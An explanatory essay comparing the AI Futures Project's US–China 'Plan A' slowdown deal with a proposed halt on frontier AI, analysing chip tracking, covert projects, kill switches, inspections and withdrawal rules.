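*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a slower race instead of a halt. Its recommended course, Plan A, is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted a dangerous race. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

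The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* divides data centres into two kinds. Inference data centres would run only approved models for customers. Research data centres could train new models, with American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices on site. Nearly all the research would be public, including the code, but the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would stay inside the data centres. Both governments would raise the permitted level of AI ability at the same time and by the same amount.

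Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing but is not a co-author, gives the main figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and chip makers keep customer records. Inspectors at the factories would track new chips. As a worst case, the plan assumes that China has hidden the other 1.5 per cent and is using them to build military AI. The project calculates that China would then need well over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

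In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. If China owned a sixth of the world's total, the covert project would have 1.5 per cent of China's chips. By the calculation in the table above, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days. Plan A therefore depends on lawful research having about 200 times as many chips, so that the covert project falls further behind every year, and not on making forbidden runs impossible.

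This ratio is the main difference between the two proposals. Under a halt, nobody trains large models lawfully, so 100,000 hidden chips might power the most advanced AI project in the world, whereas under Plan A they would hardly matter. But hidden chips alone would not be enough to use a lead in AI. Their owner would also need factories, robots and weapons, which other countries could see more easily under a halt than under Plan A, where that industry would already exist.

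Openness also helps a secret AI developer, who could copy published methods. The table below gives the project's rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak. The last column is illustrative. It assumes lawful research makes training nine times as efficient and measures the leaked share of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so a leak of half would make the secret developer's training three times as efficient.

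| Rule on research secrets | Share of progress that leaks | What 500,000 hidden chips would then be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything public | about 67 per cent | 2.2 million |
| Auditors publish edited reports | about 47 per cent | 1.4 million |
| Researchers stay inside and send nothing out | about 14 per cent | 680,000 |

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* favours the first rule anyway, because outside experts could check safety claims and companies would have less reason to race for methods they could not keep secret. To limit what leaks, the two governments would try to make progress depend more on larger training runs than on new methods, since a covert project can copy a method but not a data centre. But the stock of lawful chips would then keep growing, which would increase what each party could do if the deal ended.

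### If Plan A collapsed

The plan's answer is to destroy the chips added since the deal began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, describes two ways to do this. Each side might control a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or each might build its own new data centres within the other's reach. Under one version, Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

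If the kill switches worked, each party would be left with the chips it had before the deal, minus any that had worn out. In the scenario, the emergency halt comes in 2029, and without the deal superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. A party that went back to its old chips would therefore be about a year from superintelligence, and probably less, because it would keep everything it had learned in the meantime. By the mid-2030s it might also have copies of AI models as able as the best human experts. If the kill switches failed, it would also have many more chips.

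Plan A therefore protects well against a hidden project but rather poorly against a party openly leaving the agreement. The halt is weak against a hidden project, which would face no lawful competition, but a party that left openly would still be some years from superintelligence.

Rivals could misread an accelerated programme under Plan A too. A faster training run would be visible, because the logs would be open and the permitted level of ability would be fixed in advance. Building data centres quickly, or moving the best researchers into military laboratories, would be harder to interpret. The two governments deliberately speed up training in the early 2030s, so an observer would have to decide whether a party building faster than the schedule required wanted to earn money or was preparing to leave the deal. The kill switch makes the question less urgent, because chips built during the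 deal would be little use to a party that left it.

But kill switches might also frighten the parties. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a rivalry stable. A country with more chips from before the deal, or more hidden ones, would come out ahead if both sides destroyed the rest, so it might be tempted to press the switch first. The deal would be safer if the two sides had equal protected stocks, but the stocks would be unequal if the United States entered the deal with several times as many chips as China.

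### Keeping worst-case estimates small

The worst-case planner in the worked example reacted to the rival's estimated reserve, so inspectors can help most by narrowing that estimate. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China. If the true figure is the median, a planner who assumed the top of that range would estimate China's total at 2.8 million chips instead of 1.9 million. This overestimate factor of 1.5 is well above the 1.25 at which the reserves in the worked example stopped settling. If inspectors could account for 98.5 per cent of the chips, the factor would fall to about 1.02.

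Besides counting a rival's chips, a planner has to guess how well the rival uses them. If training efficiency triples each year, a secret lead of about ten weeks in methods would raise the factor from 1.02 back to 1.25. Inspectors would have to show that nobody had such a lead. The halt is meant to do this by preventing research. Under Plan A, projects would publish their research, which may be more reassuring because each side could see the methods used in the other's lawful projects. Neither agreement would reveal much about a secret government laboratory.

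Inspectors would check that declared data centres do what their owners say and find any that are undeclared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School, concluded that states could probably verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, the parties would fit simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and build one data centre that both trusted to analyse the records without revealing their contents. The report found the prospects much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules would face severe political obstacles.

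The cost of monitoring appears manageable. In their account of the Kokotajlo interview, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Alexander expects the technology to be ready in one to two years, while Scher and colleagues rely on an older estimate of two to five years for in-chip monitoring devices that a capable state would find hard to defeat. Until the technology is ready, both proposals would depend on inspectors walking through the data centres.

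### When inspection exposes too much

Inspectors who see enough to be sure a data centre is harmless may also see what its owner most wants to keep secret. This is why Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Letting the owner refuse access leaves a gap in the inspection and raises suspicion, as it did during the visits to Soviet laboratories.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power from the demand for it, and allots 45,000 H100-equivalents to surveillance, industry and uses close to the military. Its writer is least confident in that figure, because military AI leaves almost no public trace. If an agreement exempted that many chips for security reasons, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 260 days, and an exemption several times larger would be a reserve that nobody could inspect.

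Under the halt, owners would show inspectors their training code and data, with rules against copying. Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak, but the ban on new frontier models would make many commercial secrets less valuable. Plan A would give away most of the research, leaving inspectors little to steal except the weights. Neither proposal protects a military that wants to conceal how it uses AI. The jointly trusted data centre in the Oxford Martin report is the most promising way round this, because it would let a suspicious government check whether a rule had been broken without seeing the work. But both sides would have to trust the data centre, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose at this scale.

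Vaynman and Volpe suggest an AI cartel as an alternative. The leading states would cooperate to keep others from getting the most dangerous AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while competing with each other. A cartel needs far less inspection, because its members mainly watch exports and outsiders. But it leaves their own reserves unlimited, so it does little about their fear of each other.

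Parts of both proposals already look like a cartel. Under the halt, the parties would by default refuse to sell AI chips to any country outside the agreement, and the two founding members would control the council. Under Plan A, according to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, other countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers, who would follow the rules in return for data centres and a share of the wealth. Friedman thinks this underestimates those countries. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others have chips, machines or territory that the plan needs, and they would bargain over what they got in return. A cartel might be a sensible first step if the two governments could not yet agree to inspect each other, but the reserves would keep growing in the meantime.

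### Who would be ahead?

Even perfect monitoring would not determine which country gains from the agreement. Alexander calculates that if AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the United States would be nine times larger relative to China after ten years and could easily crush it, without either country having broken a rule on training. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. This is a serious attempt to answer the objection, but it extends inspection from data centres to much of industry, which puts more secrets at risk.

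The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A covers what each side can see and how each could destroy the other's chips, but not how they would make decisions. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, there would be no single regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, the others could verify what it was doing, and public research would let outsiders point out mistakes. These measures would help two governments that disagreed about the facts. They would help less if both agreed that a new model was risky but one needed it more, so the plan would still need a rule for disputes. The halt has such a rule, but it consists mostly of vetoes.

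Other critics think that a weaker party would gain from cheating even if its covert project failed. The scenario puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that starting one would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that slowing the United States down is itself a gain for China, so China could sign, cheat and come out ahead regardless. The reader is right that China would gain from signing in that case. But cheating would add a small chance of winning and a larger chance of being caught, which would end the slowdown China wanted. The AI Futures Project similarly explains that China would sign because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it, and because it shares some of the American fears about moving too fast.

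The American version of this objection is that the United States would give up its lead. If the agreement collapsed after years of open research, dozens of laboratories might be within reach of superintelligence, compared with one or two before the agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that better monitoring and lie detection would make both countries confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. That answers the worry about cheating, but an open withdrawal would still free everyone from the limits at once. Alexander concedes that the deal might fall apart if it lasted too long, and calls this the biggest reason not to go too slowly. He cites as precedents the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and the New START treaty, which expired in 2026.

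Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would end the United States' lead. They reply that an unrestrained race is worse for everybody, that American restraint alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too high. These arguments persuade a government that already fears losing control of AI, but Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their draft therefore includes a staged version that begins with transparency and adds limits as political support grows.

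### Making hedges less alarming

A hedge alarms a rival less if the rival knows its size, can monitor it and has agreed to it in advance. The American safeguards of 1963 met the last two conditions, and AI agreements could apply those conditions to chips. Most of the necessary rules are already in one or the other of the two draft agreements, and a treaty could combine them.

The parties could begin by declaring reserves and matching them. At the rate in the first table, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 11.7 million chip-days. If monitors detect a forbidden run within a day and the other side needs 60 days to respond, no party should have more than about 192,000 H100-equivalents that it could switch to a single run, so that the run can't finish within those 61 days. If detection took 90 days, the limit would be 78,000.

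Such a limit would have to cover commercial data centres as well as idle chips. The agreement would therefore have to restrict how many chips a party could connect together, or allow monitors to stop them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually allow this kind of control with fewer inspections.

Fast detection also removes much of the reason to have a larger reserve than the rival. If B has 100,000 chips and A takes 90 days to notice a forbidden run, A needs more than four times as many chips to finish at the same time. If A notices within a day, it needs about 1 per cent more. Matched reserves of about 100,000 chips would then give both sides nearly the same protection. The chips could be kept in sealed halls watched by each side's inspectors. A party that feared betrayal could still break the seals and use its chips, but the other side would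 notice.

Governments also need a way to ask about unclear activity before they react to it. Under the halt, the coalition would give the parties a forum for consultation and allow short-notice inspections. But the Executive Council approves those inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If that rule covers inspections, the United States or China could block one at its own sites, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation of its germ weapons in the Security Council. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless the other members voted to stop it.

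Consultation would be most useful if the answers could be checked. Suppose A's trust in B has fallen to 0.61 because of a suspicious pattern in B's power use, and B offers to replay a sample of the recorded work on a machine that A trusts. Suppose also that nine in ten honest parties could pass this test and three in ten cheats could fake a pass. A successful replay would then raise A's trust to 0.82, and a failed one would lower it to 0.18. If B could only give its word, A couldn't tell an honest answer from a false one, and its trust would stay at 0.61.

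The parties should also agree beforehand on how to respond to a violation, beginning with steps they can reverse, because an alarm may be false. Suppose that in any quarter there is a 1 per cent chance that B is cheating, and that the monitors catch every case but also raise an alarm in 2 per cent of honest quarters. Then about two-thirds of alarms would be false, and if the agreed response to the first alarm were to destroy B's data centres, A would usually be attacking a party that had kept its word. Switching off the suspect site for a few weeks would do far less harm and would stop a prohibited training run just as well. Destruction could remain the last step, for a party that refused to switch off.

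A treaty might require six months' notice of withdrawal, but a party that took back control of its chips on the day it gave notice could finish many forbidden runs in that time. The chips should stay under monitoring until the notice period ends, so that the other parties have the full six months to negotiate or prepare their own reserves.
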